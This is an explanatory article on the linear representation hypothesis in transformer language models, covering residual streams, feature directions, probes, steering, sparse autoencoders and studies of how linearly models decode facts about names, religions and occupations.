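# Linear representations of features in transformers, and the limits of treating concepts as single directions

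## Activations, features and directions

The linear representation hypothesis is a claim about how neural networks, particularly language models, hold information while they run. A language model turns every piece of text into a long list of numbers. According to the hypothesis, a property of the text, such as "this name belongs to a Beatle", corresponds to a direction in the space of those lists, and a list that carries several properties is roughly the sum of the matching directions. Many tools in interpretability, the field that studies what happens inside neural networks, are built on the assumption that the hypothesis is true.

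### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model looks up a vector for each token, called the embedding, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer consists of attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention carries information from earlier token positions to later ones, so the vector at "McCartney" can include information about the "Paul" before it. The MLP processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a score for every possible next token.

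The vector at one layer and one token position is an activation. Neither attention nor the MLP overwrites it. Each computes a new vector from the old one and adds the result:

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + F_l(x_l)$$

At any depth, the activation equals the embedding plus everything the layers have added so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel. Layers exchange information only by reading from the stream and adding to it, and the stream itself computes nothing. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer subtracts it, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components clear out old information this way to make room.

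Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so if one layer adds a vector for musicians and another adds one for the English, the activation at "McCartney" contains both. But subtracting one of them can also change what later layers add, as *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains. Suppose a researcher adds a vector $v$ at layer 10. Layer 11 passes its whole input through nonlinear functions, so its contribution changes in some complicated way, as does that of every later layer. By layer 20 the activation differs from the original by $v$ plus all those changes, which no simple formula predicts. The note concludes that methods that rely on adding vectors have to be justified by their results, not by the architecture. That seems right, because the additive stream makes linear features a natural guess but does not prove that they exist.

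Not every new model simply sums its layers' outputs. The technical report *Motif 3* (2026) describes a language model with several parallel streams that mix as they pass through the network. *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (2026) discusses layers that take a learned mixture of all earlier outputs, whereas an ordinary transformer adds them with equal weight. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) points out that most interpretability techniques assume a single stream and do not carry over directly to models with parallel streams. Most of the evidence on linear features comes from single-stream models, ranging from GPT-2 to Llama 3.

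### Directions, dot products and interference

A direction is a vector of length one. Real activations have thousands of dimensions, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the activation is $a = (4, 3)$, which has length 5, and the directions are $u = (1, 0)$ and $v = (0.6, 0.8)$. The dot product is the sum of the products of matching coordinates, so $a \cdot u = 4$ and $a \cdot v = 2.4 + 2.4 = 4.8$. It measures how far the activation extends along the direction. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors, so it depends only on the angle between them. It is 0.8 for $u$ and 0.96 for $v$. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, −1 means they point in opposite directions, and 0 means they are orthogonal (at right angles), as $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ are.

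Orthogonality matters when two features share a space. Adding two units of $(0, 1)$, which is orthogonal to $u$, changes the activation to $(4, 5)$ and leaves its dot product with $u$ at 4. Adding two units of $v$ instead gives $(5.2, 4.6)$, and the dot product with $u$ rises to 5.2 because $v$ is not orthogonal to $u$. This change in the reading for one feature, caused by adding another, is called interference.

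Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, write the general case as a sum. If features $f_1, f_2, \ldots$ are present with strengths $x_1, x_2, \ldots$, the activation is

$$x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + \ldots$$

where $W_i$ is the direction that belongs to feature $i$. The features themselves are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input: a model may need many layers to settle which Paul a sentence is about. Only the last step, from the strength of the feature to the vector, is linear.

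$W_i$ is the feature's writing direction, the vector added to the activation when the feature is present. Recovering the feature's strength requires a reading direction, a vector whose dot product with the activation equals $x_i$, and this is often a different vector. In the example, $u$ is a poor reading direction for its own feature because its dot product with $v$ is not zero. The vector $(1, -0.75)$ is better because its dot product is 1 with $u$ and 0 with $v$, and it gives 1.75 on both $(4, 3)$ and $(5.2, 4.6)$. Writing and reading directions coincide when all the writing directions are orthogonal. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) therefore treat linear storage and linear readout as separate claims in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*.

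A space of 4,096 dimensions can hold at most 4,096 mutually orthogonal directions. A network can represent more features than that by using directions that are only nearly orthogonal, which is called superposition. These features interfere with one another, but the interference stays low as long as few of them are active at once.

### Probes, means, steering and dictionaries

A linear probe is a classifier trained on a model's activations while the model stays fixed. The researcher collects activations for examples with known labels, such as names of musicians and names of other people, and fits a vector $w$ and a number $b$ so that $w \cdot a + b$ is positive for the musicians. If the probe also works on new names, the activations contain the information in a form that a dot product can extract. The probe's accuracy can depend heavily on how the researcher defines the property. *A Survey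 on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a small transformer that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. On the same network and boards, probes for whether a disc was black or white were right 62–75% of the time, while probes for whether it was "mine" or "yours", relative to the player to move, reached 99%.

The difference-of-means direction needs no training. It is the mean activation of the examples that have a property minus the mean activation of those that lack it, so anything equally common in both groups cancels. A trained probe generally finds a different vector, and *stefanhex's shortform* explains why. Suppose true and false statements differ by a shift along $u = (1, 0)$, while all statements also vary along $v = (0.6, 0.8)$ for an unrelated reason. The difference of means is then $u$, the writing direction. The probe that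 best separates the groups points along $(0.8, -0.6)$, at right angles to $v$, which is the reading direction from above, rescaled. This example assumes that truth is uncorrelated with the variation along $v$. When two properties are correlated, the difference of means for one also picks up the other. Every Beatle came from Liverpool, for example, so the mean of the Beatles minus the mean of other musicians will include a large Liverpool component.

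In steering, a researcher adds a multiple of a vector to the activation at a chosen layer, lets the model continue, and examines its output. The best-known example, which Lee and colleagues also cite, is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. When researchers amplified it, the model's answers shifted toward the bridge. Steering can show that a direction affects the output, which a probe alone cannot.

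Unlike a probe or a difference of means, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't require anyone to name a property first. It is a small separate network that converts an activation into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, then uses those numbers as weights to rebuild the activation as a sum of vectors from a large dictionary. As a paper in Anthropic's online journal, the Transformer Circuits Thread, describes, training penalizes errors in the rebuilt activation and the total size of the weights; the second penalty pushes most of the weights to zero. Each dictionary vector is a candidate feature direction. Training doesn't test whether a vector means anything to a human reader, so people or other language models label it afterwards by looking at the texts on which it is active. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained 256 SAEs on the layers and sublayers of Llama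 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. Each SAE's dictionary has about 32,000 or 128,000 entries, compared with 4,096 dimensions in the model's residual stream.

### From word vectors to a hypothesis

The idea that directions can represent concepts is older than the transformer. In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) found that, in the word vectors learned by an earlier kind of language model, pairs of words in the same relation tended to differ by about the same vector. To answer "man is to king as woman is to what?", they took the vector for "king", subtracted "man", added "woman", and searched the vocabulary for the vector with the highest cosine similarity to the result, which was the vector for "queen". On a test of 8,000 grammatical analogies (good is to better as rough is to what?), their best vectors got 39.6% right, compared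 with a fraction of a percent for guessing. GloVe, a set of word vectors from 2014, scored 75% on what had become the standard analogy test.

That test was narrow, with more than half of its semantic questions about countries and their capitals. Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016), in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, built a broader one, the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS), with 40 relations, 50 word pairs for each and 99,200 questions. GloVe vectors they trained themselves scored 80.4% on the old test and 28.5% on BATS. The scoring was also generous, because the search skips the three words in the question, so "king" can never be the answer to its own analogy, however close its vector is to the predicted one.

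Accuracy varied widely by relation, and the king and queen example makes adding and subtracting vectors look more reliable than it is. Gladkova and colleagues also tested vectors built from word counts, varying how much surrounding text went into the counts. At the best setting for each relation, these vectors got 79% of the capitals right, but only 19% of the questions that asked for a famous person's nationality and 20% of those that asked for an occupation. A later comparison, *Wide range screening of algorithmic bias in word embedding models* (2019), found a similar spread for four sets of GloVe vectors, which scored 51–64% on inflections such as plurals and past tenses, and under 10% on relations such as synonymy and part to whole. Gladkova and colleagues leave open whether low scores mean that the vectors lack the information or that they contain it in a form that adding and subtracting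 does not recover.

Lee and colleagues trace the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" to a 1976 cognitive science paper about whether people picture numbers along a line in the head. The phrase began to spread in its present sense with the 2022 toy-model paper, whose main subject was superposition. Two papers used the term that year, 11 in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025. Including three earlier papers, the total was 612 by December 2025. A large share of these papers assume the hypothesis rather than test it, and use it to justify probes, steering or SAEs. They differ in exactly what they assume, and a later piece in the Transformer Circuits Thread acknowledges that the 2022 definition was confusing.

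### John and Paul

Anyone can browse dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B on Neuronpedia, a website that shows each entry's machine-written label and the next tokens whose scores the entry raises most. One entry at layer 22, labeled "references to The Beatles and their music", is active on about one token in 2,200 and raises the scores of "McCartney", "Beatles", "Liverpool" and "Lennon". Another entry in the same dictionary, labeled as biblical figures and narratives, raises the scores of "Jesus", "disciples", "Luke", "Peter" and "Matthew".

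The labels may be inaccurate. Neuronpedia labels one entry at layer 25 as being about apostles. This entry raises "les" and "olic", which complete "apostles" and "apostolic", but also "rophe" and "asy", which complete "apostrophe" and "apostasy", so it seems to be for words that begin with "apost". A better candidate for the apostles as people is another entry in the same dictionary, with a vaguer label about historical figures in religious contexts. According to Neuronpedia's list, it raises "Acts", "Damascus", "Paul", "Saul" and "Peter".

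John and Paul are names of both apostles and Beatles. Gladkova and colleagues could avoid this kind of ambiguity in their questions on occupations, and they left out the prophet Muhammad because so many people share his name. A language model, however, has to process whatever names appear in its input. In the models discussed here, an activation depends only on its own token and the ones before it. When a text opens with "Paul", the vector at that position is therefore the same whether the next word is "McCartney" or "the", as in "Paul the apostle".

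An apostles direction and a Beatles direction might point in somewhat similar directions because the two groups share names, or they might be close to orthogonal because the groups have little else in common. If the vector at "Paul" contains some of each, could a dot product measure one without picking up the other?

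## What the linear claim says, in its stronger and weaker forms

The term "linear representation hypothesis" is used for several different claims, and different evidence would refute each one. Only some of them imply that a dot product can measure "is a Beatle" at the token "Paul" without also picking up "is an apostle".

### One dimension, or just linear arithmetic

*Toy Models of Superposition* defines a linear representation as a weighted sum of feature directions. Chris Olah, a co-author of the paper, later wrote in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that this definition conflates two claims. The first is that features are one-dimensional, so a single number along a single direction captures everything about a feature. The second is that features are mathematically linear, which Olah describes with two properties. Composition as addition means that a model represents two features together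 by adding their vectors. Intensity as scaling means that it represents more of a feature with a longer vector in the same direction.

A feature can have both properties and still need several dimensions. For example, its values might lie along a curve. Each point on the curve defines a ray from zero, and moving out along the ray changes the feature's intensity but not its meaning. A researcher who probes for one fixed value still finds one direction. Olah considers linearity the deeper of the two claims. Most interpretability work carries over with little change if some features have several dimensions, but researchers have to rethink even how to interpret a model's weights if adding and scaling fail.

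Some language models place the days of the week on a circle, which is evidence against one-dimensionality but not against linearity. Refuting linearity would take something like a vector whose length changes its meaning. Lee and colleagues list one such case, from a recurrent network, an older design than the transformer. The network stores a token's position in concentric layers, so a longer vector stands for a different position rather than more of the same thing.

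### "Is a Buddhist" and "religion"

Some of the confusion about dimensions comes from what people count as one concept. "Is a Buddhist" is binary, while "religion" is a variable with many values. Suppose a researcher averages a model's activations over many Buddhists, many Christians and many Muslims, subtracts the overall mean, and gets three corners of an equilateral triangle (the numbers are invented):

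| Group | Mean activation | Dot product with (1, 0) | Dot product with (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buddhists | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Christians | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Muslims | (−0.5, −0.87) | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The direction (1, 0) separates Buddhists from the others, since only Buddhists have a value above zero. By symmetry, the other two corners of the triangle supply directions for "is a Christian" and "is a Muslim". But no single direction is enough to represent religion as a whole. The direction (1, 0) gives Christians and Muslims the same value. The direction (0, 1) gives the three religions different values, but it puts Buddhists in the middle, where a point halfway between Christians and Muslims would also land. Avoiding both problems takes two coordinates, so the religion variable spans a plane even though each of its values has its own direction. Four equally distant religions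 would form a tetrahedron and need three dimensions.

The three directions also sum to zero, and each pair has a cosine of −0.5, so moving an activation along the Buddhist direction moves it away from both other groups. This fits values that are mutually exclusive, as religions mostly are.

Park and colleagues have proposed this kind of geometry for language models. As *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) summarizes their work, a categorical concept corresponds to a shape whose corners are the vectors of its members, typically a simplex (a triangle, a tetrahedron or the equivalent in more dimensions). *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026) cites the same work when it calls one direction per concept an oversimplification. Any three points not on a line form a triangle, so the triangle itself is not much of a finding. The testable claim is that each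 religion has a stable vector, so that being Buddhist shifts the activation in about the same way for a monk, an actor and a king.

Religion can be described as one two-dimensional feature or three one-dimensional ones, and the choice is partly a matter of convenience. Olah suggests looking for continuity. If a model places "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, it makes sense to treat the days as one continuous feature. Religions have no obvious intermediate points like this, so treating them as three separate features seems more natural.

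### All features or some

In 2024 Lewis Smith distinguished a strong form of the hypothesis, in which all the features a network uses are linear directions, from a weak form, in which some are. Lee and colleagues adopt this distinction.

A single counterexample would refute the strong form, and Lee and colleagues think the circles and the onion refute it. A defender could reply that a circle is two features, one for each coordinate. But if defenders can redescribe every awkward case as several directions, the strong form becomes impossible to refute too. It is testable only if researchers decide what counts as a feature before they look at the geometry.

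No counterexample can refute the weak form, that some features are directions, because its defender can always say that the case was not one of the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore doubt that it deserves to be called a hypothesis. Their logic is right, but the weak form needs only one good example to be true, and the Othello board and the Golden Gate Bridge are good examples. It is almost certainly true, but it doesn't help predict whether the next feature will be a direction, so finding a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge does not make it any more certain that there is one for apostles.

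Results that seem to be about the same feature may be about different ones. Lee and colleagues point out that one study of gender tested whether a vector turns "king" into "queen", while another looked at gender bias in sentences about a nurse. New models also keep replacing the ones researchers have studied, and a direction found in one model may not exist in the next.

### Adding up and reading out

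Garg and colleagues divide the hypothesis differently. They define a feature as a function $z_i$ that assigns a number to every text $\ell$, such as 1 if the text is about dogs and 0 otherwise. The feature exists whether or not any model represents it. They write linear representation, the weighted sum from the last section, as $f(\ell) = \sum_i z_i(\ell)\, a_i$, where $f(\ell)$ is the activation.

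Linear accessibility is the claim that each feature has a vector $b_i$ whose dot product with the activation gives the feature's value to within some error $\epsilon$, for every text in a stated set:

$$|b_i \cdot f(\ell) - z_i(\ell)| < \epsilon$$

Here $a_i$ is the writing vector and $b_i$ is the reading vector. Substituting the first formula into the second gives the value read for feature $i$, which is the sum of $z_j(\ell)\,(b_i \cdot a_j)$ over all features $j$. The reading is clean only if $b_i \cdot a_j$ is close to zero whenever $i$ and $j$ differ. The writing vectors need not be orthogonal to each other, as the two-dimensional example in the last section showed.

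A construction by Garg and colleagues gives an extreme example. In a four-dimensional version, a model writes "cat" as $(1, 0, 3, 0)$ and "happy" as $(0, 1, 3, 0)$. These vectors have a cosine of 0.9, so they point in nearly the same direction. The reading vectors are $(1, 0, 0, 3)$ for "cat" and $(0, 1, 0, 3)$ for "happy". The "cat" reading vector has a dot product of 1 with the "cat" writing vector and 0 with the "happy" one, so it measures "cat" perfectly, even though its cosine with the "cat" writing vector is only 0.1. So even if the apostles and Beatles directions overlap heavily, a dot product could in principle measure one without the other. The construction requires long vectors, however. Garg and colleagues prove that if all the reading and writing vectors have lengths close to 1 and the readings are accurate, each feature's two vectors nearly coincide and different features are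 nearly orthogonal.

A feature can be represented linearly and still be hard for a linear decoder to recover. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) gives the smallest example, with two features that share one dimension. Each feature is on independently with probability $p$, and the model stores $h = x_1 - x_2$. A decoder that takes the positive part of $h$ as the first feature and the positive part of $-h$ as the second makes a mistake only when both are on and cancel. At $p = 0.01$ it recovers 99% of each feature's variance, while the best linear decoder recovers 50% however rare the features are. A weak linear probe result therefore doesn't prove that a feature is missing. Olah considered making "almost linearly readable" a third property of linear representations, but was not confident that it belonged in the definition.

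At least in vision models, features often seem to be linearly accessible without being linearly represented. *Beyond Decodability* reports that in vision models trained from scratch, a linear probe can often decode features even though the activations are not sums of parts. The additive structure appeared only when the training data were very diverse.

A linear probe can succeed even on an untrained network. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) passed two numbers through a network with random weights. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe recovered both numbers almost perfectly. This works because a wide random network computes so many nonlinear functions of its input that some weighted sum of them will approximate nearly any smooth target.

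Kutluozen and colleagues therefore also ran the regression in reverse, to measure how much of the variance in the activations the two numbers explain. The numbers explained about 20% in the random network and 99% in a network of the same design that was trained to output them, with a penalty on large weights. They then tested DINOv3, a pretrained vision transformer, on computer-drawn scenes of people and animals. A probe recovered 88% of the variance in the objects' positions, but the positions explained only 18% of the variance in the activations, compared with 2% in an untrained copy. The low figure is evidence against the idea that the positions are the main axes along which DINOv3 organizes scenes, which is a stronger claim than linear representation. It isn't evidence against any particular direction, because in a model that stores thousands of features, little of the variance will come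 from each.

Probes can also succeed too easily on language models. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) found that 89% of 1,620 candidate cases were decodable in three models doing arithmetic. The subspaces for most pairs of concepts overlapped more than chance would predict, partly because related quantities depend on the same digits. The paper concludes that a probe's accuracy alone is not evidence of structure specific to one concept.

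### Claims about one model, layer and dataset

Lee and colleagues propose a definition that a single experiment could refute. It fixes a model $M$, a layer or other location $l$, a feature $f$ with true values $y_f(x)$, a distribution $D$ of inputs, a measure of error $\ell_f$ and a tolerance $\varepsilon$. The feature is linearly represented there if some matrix $W$ and vector $b$ satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\ell_f\big(W\,\mathrm{emb}_M^{(l)}(x) + b,\; y_f(x)\big)\right] \le \varepsilon$$

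where $\mathrm{emb}_M^{(l)}(x)$ is the activation. An example would be the claim that, at layer 22 of Llama 3.1 8B, a linear classifier can tell Beatles from other musicians in news articles with at most 5% errors. If no classifier does that well, the claim is false. If one does, the claim is true for musicians in news articles, but it may fail once the dataset includes the New Testament.

The evidence for linear structure depends on the layer. According to Lee and colleagues, the main theoretical arguments apply only to the last layer, while experiments usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. Nobody has fully explained this mismatch.

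The clearest evidence that the dataset matters comes from *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li et al., 2026). They trained a probe on Google's open model Gemma 3 27B to separate true from false answers to yes-or-no questions, and it worked well on new questions. But after they told the model it was "opposite day" and showed it a few reversed answers, the probe scored false answers as more factual than true ones. Adding opposite-day examples to the training data made the probe more robust, but it failed in other conversations. After a replayed dialogue in which an AI discusses its own consciousness, the probe still worked on basic science questions, but its scores for questions about the model's consciousness reversed.

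The probe may have tracked something like "the answer that fits this conversation" all along, rather than truth. Lampinen and colleagues consider a similar explanation for the opposite-day result. That would be a different feature, and the claim about it would need its own test. Either way, the claim "Gemma represents truth as a direction" is incomplete without a statement of which conversations it covers.

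Lee and colleagues' inequality covers only whether a linear function can recover the feature, which they call the formation of a representation. This is a form of linear accessibility, so a wide enough random network could satisfy it. Under a separate part of their definition, the model uses the representation if a specified change to the activation produces the matching change in the output. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots, adds a step between these two by separating weak from strong decodability. Decodability is weak if a probe works on new examples of the kind it was trained on, and strong if the same probe still works after researchers deliberately change the inputs that determine the feature. Neither establishes steerability, which requires the model to use the signal in its decisions.

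The local definition makes the hypothesis refutable if researchers fix the feature, dataset and tolerance in advance. In Othello, the poor results for "black or white" refuted one local claim and the excellent results for "mine or yours" confirmed another, but someone who treated the two as the same feature could always have kept searching for a version that worked. Because a local claim supports nothing beyond its own setting, conditional generalizations are more useful. Lee and colleagues describe work by Merullo and colleagues, who found linear structure for relations whose terms often occur together in the training data, such as country and capital, but none for rarer ones, such as company and CEO. That pattern predicts results for relations nobody has tried yet, and those results could refute it.

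### Which changes leave a representation the same

A change of coordinates can alter the angle between two features without altering a feature's value or the model's output. In the last section's example, the activation was $(4, 3)$, the writing directions were $u = (1, 0)$ and $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, and the reading vector $(1, -0.75)$ gave 1.75. Suppose someone doubles the first coordinate of every activation and adjusts the weights that read it so that the model's output stays the same. The activation becomes $(8, 3)$ and the writing vectors become $(2, 0)$ and $(1.2, 0.8)$. The first coordinate of the reading vector is halved, and the new vector $(0.5, -0.75)$ still gives 1.75. But the cosine between the two writing vectors rises from 0.6 to 0.83.

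Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that the hypothesis is a family of claims that differ in which changes of coordinates count as redescription. (A group is a set of transformations that can be combined and undone.) Some versions treat a feature as a fixed displacement, like the step from "king" to "queen". Others treat it as something a probe reads, as one term in a sum, or as a subspace. All of these can still hold after any invertible linear change of coordinates, provided the vectors change along with the activations. But the evidence for them often consists of cosines and lengths. Only rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling preserve cosines in general, and rescaling changes lengths.

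The strict form of the displacement version, as *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) explains, requires every pair of inputs that differ only in the concept to differ by a vector in one common cone, meaning that the differences may vary in length but not in direction. A single pair that differs in another direction refutes it. The paper connects this form to a graded score from neuroscience that measures how nearly parallel the differences are, which is more practical for real models. Neither form fits every concept, because both rely on pairs that differ only in the concept, and such pairs can be hard to find. "King" has an obvious female counterpart, but it is hard to think of a name that differs from "McCartney" only in not being a Beatle's.

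Yao and colleagues find researchers switching between versions of the linear claim within one study. For example, Arditi and colleagues computed a difference-of-means vector for refusal. They added the vector to activations, which depends on its length, and separately removed the component of activations along it, which depends only on its direction. Both interventions worked, and they presented the results as evidence for a single refusal direction. Yao and colleagues argue that neither result supports a conclusion that strong.

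The model's design also limits which angles are meaningful. Attention compares vectors called queries and keys by their dot product. In the standard design, applying an invertible matrix to all the queries and a compensating one to all the keys leaves every attention score unchanged. The cosine between two keys can therefore change without affecting what the model computes. This operation doesn't change the residual stream, so it isn't a reason to avoid measuring cosines there.

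Yao and colleagues accept that the angles in a trained model are facts about that model, but they treat those angles as specific to one training run until someone finds them again in others. That is a fair demand, and it applies directly to claims that two features are orthogonal. Orthogonality also depends on how one measures angles. Park and colleagues use a "causal inner product", chosen to make concepts that can vary independently orthogonal, and it can give a different angle from the ordinary dot product. The choice of measure can therefore change whether the apostles and Beatles directions count as orthogonal, but it doesn't affect whether some linear probe can read one without the other.

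## Evidence for directions of names, religions and professions

Several research groups have tested whether a linear map can recover facts about a person or company from the activation at the name. Accuracy depends heavily on the kind of fact. In two open models, such a map usually predicts the religion the model associates with a name. It predicts a person's occupation in about 50% to 70% of cases and almost never predicts a company's chief executive.

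### From a name to an answer

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, treat a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as Miles Davis, "plays the instrument" and trumpet. Given the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, first builds up an activation $s$ at the last token of the name. Many layers later it arrives at an activation $o$ at the end of the prompt, from which it predicts "trumpet". The computation from $s$ to $o$ is highly nonlinear. Hernandez and colleagues tried to replace all of it with one matrix and one constant vector:

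1. They pick eight musicians and run the prompt for each, with the other seven and their instruments as worked examples.
2. For each musician they compute the Jacobian $J_i$, a matrix of derivatives that describes how $o$ responds to a small change in $s$.
3. They average the eight matrices to get $W$, and average the remainders $o_i - J_i s_i$ to get $b$.
4. For a new musician they compute $\hat{o} = \beta W s + b$ and pass the result through the model's own output layer to get a predicted token.

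Derivatives at single points understate how much $o$ changes from one musician to another, so the method includes a correction factor $\beta$, set to 2.25 for GPT-J. Because the derivatives come from the model itself, the method avoids a common worry about probes, that a trained classifier may learn to solve the task on its own.

The researchers score the map on faithfulness and causality. Faithfulness is the share of new subjects for which the map's top token matches the model's. To measure causality, they run the map backwards to calculate the change in $s$ that should turn "trumpet" into "guitar", make that change inside the model, and count how often the model then predicts "guitar".

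A successful map also supplies reading directions. The model scores a token by the dot product of its final activation with a vector for that token (leaving aside a normalization step). If $u$ belongs to "guitar" and $v$ to "trumpet", the map's score for guitar minus its score for trumpet is

$$(u - v) \cdot (\beta W s + b) = \beta W^{\top}(u - v) \cdot s + \text{constant}$$

so the vector $\beta W^{\top}(u - v)$ tells guitarists from trumpeters by a dot product with the activation at the name. A simpler map, which adds one fixed vector to $s$ in the manner of the king and queen arithmetic, matched the model much less often.

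### Religion, occupation and chief executives

Hernandez and colleagues built maps for 47 relations, and faithfulness in GPT-J exceeded 60% for almost half of them. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, repeated the measurement for 28 of the relations on OLMo-3-7B, a newer open model with public training data. The relations about people, with company CEOs for comparison, came out as follows:

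| Relation | Examples | Possible answers | GPT-J faithfulness | GPT-J causality | OLMo-3-7B faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name to birthplace | 31 | 8 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Name to religion | 31 | 5 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Person to native language | 919 | 30 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Lead singer to band | 21 | 21 | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Person to instrument | 513 | 6 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
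| Person to occupation | 821 | 31 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Person to father | 991 | 968 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| Company to CEO | 298 | 287 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.05 |

The evidence on religion is thin. The dataset has 31 names and five religions, and Hernandez and colleagues scored the map only on names for which GPT-J gave the expected answer, about 17 in a typical run. They also classify the relation as "bias", because the expected answer is the religion a name suggests, which may not be the religion of a particular person with that name. A score of 0.80 therefore means that GPT-J's association between names and religions is close to linear. It is little evidence about how GPT-J represents the religion of someone whose name suggests a different one.

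Rohweder and colleagues chose the layer and $\beta$ separately for each relation, using the same names they then scored, and they counted agreement with the model's answer even when that answer was wrong. Both choices make the two columns hard to compare, so the rise to 0.97 in OLMo doesn't show that newer models are more linear.

There is far more data on occupation, though GPT-J named the right occupation for only about 130 of the 821 people. For those people, the map matched the model 49% of the time. That is much better than guessing among 31 possible answers, but about half of the model's correct answers depended on something the map missed. Rewording the prompt (from "works as a" to "By profession", for example) made little difference. The reverse case, from a profession to the gender people associate with it, scored 0.98. That result is relevant to attempts to remove gender from professions,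 but it comes from only about ten professions.

None of these scores measures the angle between the directions for two religions or two professions. They also don't show that "is a Buddhist" shifts the activation in the same way for a monk and an actor, because a map can give the right answer for both even if their activations differ in many other ways.

Linear methods fail most clearly on chief executives. GPT-J could name the CEOs of dozens of companies, yet no linear method that Hernandez and colleagues tried reached more than 6% at any layer. They suggest that the set of possible names is too large for the model to encode linearly at a single layer, so it decodes the answer in several steps. The number of possible names can't fully explain the failure, because GPT-J's map for countries and capitals reached 0.88 even though nearly every country needs a different answer. But that relation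 includes only 24 countries, all well known.

A low score could also come from the method, since a map estimated from eight examples may miss a linear relation that a better estimate would find. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe to reproduce the model's own probabilities for each answer, without using derivatives, and found linear structure that the older method had missed. They asked about sentences, for example whether one was in the past tense, so their results don't settle whether the CEO relation is linear. The probe reproduced the answers about tense almost exactly in Llama 3.1 8B but noticeably less well in Gemma 2 2B.

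Some scores are too high because both studies count an answer as correct if its first token is correct. When asked where people studied, OLMo predicted "University" as the next token for 54 of 91 people, so a map can score well on this relation without encoding which university anyone attended.

### What the maps pick up

Rohweder and colleagues found that they could predict which relations a linear map would capture well by using a prompt that doesn't mention the relation. They placed each name in the prompt "{} is known for", averaged the model's derivatives over other entities of the same type, and used the result to rank the whole vocabulary for that name. They then checked how high this ranking placed the answer the model gives when asked about a relation such as occupation. Across the 28 relations, the typical rank correlated with the linear map's faithfulness at 0.74 in OLMo and between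 0.43 and 0.69 in six other models.

Their explanation is that a relation is linearly decodable to the extent that its answer is salient, meaning already prominent in what the name evokes. This is consistent with religion and native language, which many names strongly suggest, being easier to decode linearly than fathers and CEOs, which few names bring to mind. However, the evidence is correlational, and salience predicted decodability poorly for relations with very few or very many possible answers.

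A second experiment suggests that the matrix $W$ may not be very specific to its relation. For 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, the capital map gave the correct capital for 12. Rohweder and colleagues then kept its constant $b$ but replaced $\beta W s$ with the corresponding term from the map for largest cities. This hybrid still gave 12 correct capitals, while the constant alone gave none. The same swap between the maps for an athlete's sport and playing position also left most answers intact. The constant seems to select the kind of answer, while the matrix extracts whatever is prominent about the subject. If religion and occupation behave the same way, which this study did not test, a direction used to detect "is a musician" from a name may succeed largely because of the answers it is compared with.

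The maps can recover a fact even when the model's output is false. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J 11,891 prompts that repeated a falsehood, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then asked it to complete the sentence again. The model gave the true answer 2% of the time, while the map, applied to the activation at the subject, ranked it first 54% of the time.

### How often the facts appear in training

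Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, looked for the cause in the training data. They counted how often the subjects and objects of factual relations appeared together in the training text of OLMo-7B and OLMo-1B, and compared the counts with the causality of the linear maps at eight stages of training. They also tested the fully trained GPT-J. Causality had a correlation of 0.82 with average co-occurrence, 0.66 with subject frequency alone and 0.59 with object frequency alone.

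They also found that OLMo-7B's map for a relation was nearly always good, with average causality above 0.9, once the relation's subjects and objects had co-occurred about 1,000 times on average. The threshold was about 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, it did not matter whether the count was reached early or late in training. Some relations had good maps below the threshold, so reaching it was sufficient in these models but not necessary.

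A model can state a fact correctly without having a consistent linear map for it. Given five worked examples, OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, but the linear map's causality score was only 44%. Stars and their constellations appeared together about 21 times on average in the training data.

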